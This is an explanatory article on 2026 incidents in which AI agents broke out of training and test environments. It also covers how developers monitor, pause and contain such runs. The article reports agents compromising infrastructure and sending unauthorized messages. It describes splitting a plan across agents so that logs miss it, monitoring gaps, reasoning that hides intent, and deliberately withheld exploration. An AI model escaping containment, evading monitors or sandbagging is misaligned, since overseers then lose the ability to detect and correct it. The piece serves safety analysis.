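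A plan shared by several agents is harder to detect this way. The July agents divided the work, so one agent's log might contain only a search for passwords and another's only a request for help. The records can also have gaps. In October, METR and Redwood reported a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

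The chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. In July the agents' reasoning was often candid. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed the risk against the goal. OpenAI calculates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor wasn't running on that evaluation. Business Today reports that when OpenAI later replayed the activity with its wider set of safeguards, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The September incident is better evidence that monitoring works, because the monitors had to catch something new. Incidents that no monitor flagged are less likely to be reported.

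OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Unfaithful written reasoning reduces it. Rewarding a model for passing a monitor can teach it concealment, as in the work of Baker and co-workers. For this reason, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that automated graders not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

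Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning monitorable. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable, even though the model's graders do not see the chain of thought. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has also found that monitoring generally becomes harder as models become more capable.

All of these signals are reliable only if a model's attempts in training reflect what it can do. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed that developers can train a model to withhold exploration, so that later reinforcement learning fails to bring out an ability the model already has. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Monitors detected these models, but Jang and colleagues had trained the models to follow fairly simple strategies.

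### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI shut down the research model behind the July breach and, on 25 July, stopped training it and the models derived from it. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. On 31 August, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed pretraining new models by six weeks, though InfoCom reports that the company described that decision as unrelated to any security incident.

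A pause stops new trials, but it doesn't change what a model has already learned. Its value depends on what developers do in the meantime. During the pause that followed the September incident, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Wide exploration is useful in such tests because agents that are good at finding loopholes can find them for developers to fix. But a later model may find flaws that these agents couldn't.

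On 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure, which in outline works like this:

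1. The training team documents how it has repaired flawed tasks, isolated the run and set up live monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders in research and safety review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
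5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company pauses every run that depends on it.

The proposal also includes penalties for hacking, checks on whether models recognise that they are being tested, and records that nobody can alter. It covers only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model.

OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation, and exploration is one reason. Unlike an approved aircraft design, which stays fixed, a policy changes with every update. By the arithmetic used for the drone's crashes, ruling out a breach rate of one in a million would take about three million attempts without a breach, and by then the policy would be different. A safety case therefore has to rely mostly on containment and monitoring, which don't require anyone to predict what the agent will try.

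By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A central system called Control Room checks each job's permission and can cut off the job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. OpenAI confirmed on 18 November that it trains frontier models without live internet access and that its requirements slow down releases.

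Outsiders are also starting to examine training itself. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November, and one of them, METR, will study the alignment and monitoring of the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research, another of the four, will test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, which is close to testing what exploration reinforced. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential evidence for them, so readers may sometimes be unable to check a conclusion.

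### What observation can show without a comparison group

These incidents show that language-model agents can break out of restrictions during training and tests, and that developers can sometimes catch them within minutes. Like the older case reports, they don't show how often this happens. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and California's attorney general, who is suing the company, alleges 80 incidents involving a loss of control. Neither figure comes with the number of attempts in which nothing happened. If a company finds four breaches in two million rollouts one month and eight in four million the next, the count has doubled even though the agents break out at the same rate.

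A trend within one training run is more informative. OpenAI found that probing and unauthorised messages increased as training went on, which is what reinforcement would produce. But the model also became more capable during the run, and the agents had more of one another's notes to read. Reinforcement, greater capability and more notes could each have raised the rates without the agents exploring more widely.

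The balloon test over the Pacific showed that the learned policy flew better than Loon's earlier controller, which faced similar conditions. But the test couldn't show that wide exploration was the reason, because the two controllers differed in almost everything else.

After the July breach, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. The conditions a trained model runs under can therefore affect its behavior greatly, even when its parameters stay the same. But the instructions and software changed together, so the figure doesn't separate their effects, and neither is a measure of exploration in training.

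OpenAI's guidelines say that after a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by removing one ingredient of the training at a time, or by sampling the model again from the same point to see how often the behaviour returns. Researchers could treat exploration as one of these ingredients and change only the temperature or the number of rollouts per problem.

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a hacking rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000, researchers would need about 24,000 independent attempts at each setting. Attempts within a training run aren't independent, because the model repeats hacks that have been reinforced, so researchers would also have to repeat whole runs. Repeating runs is affordable with small models, as Deng and colleagues showed with their 325 runs. For the largest models, a single run is so expensive that developers may never have more than one to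 observe.
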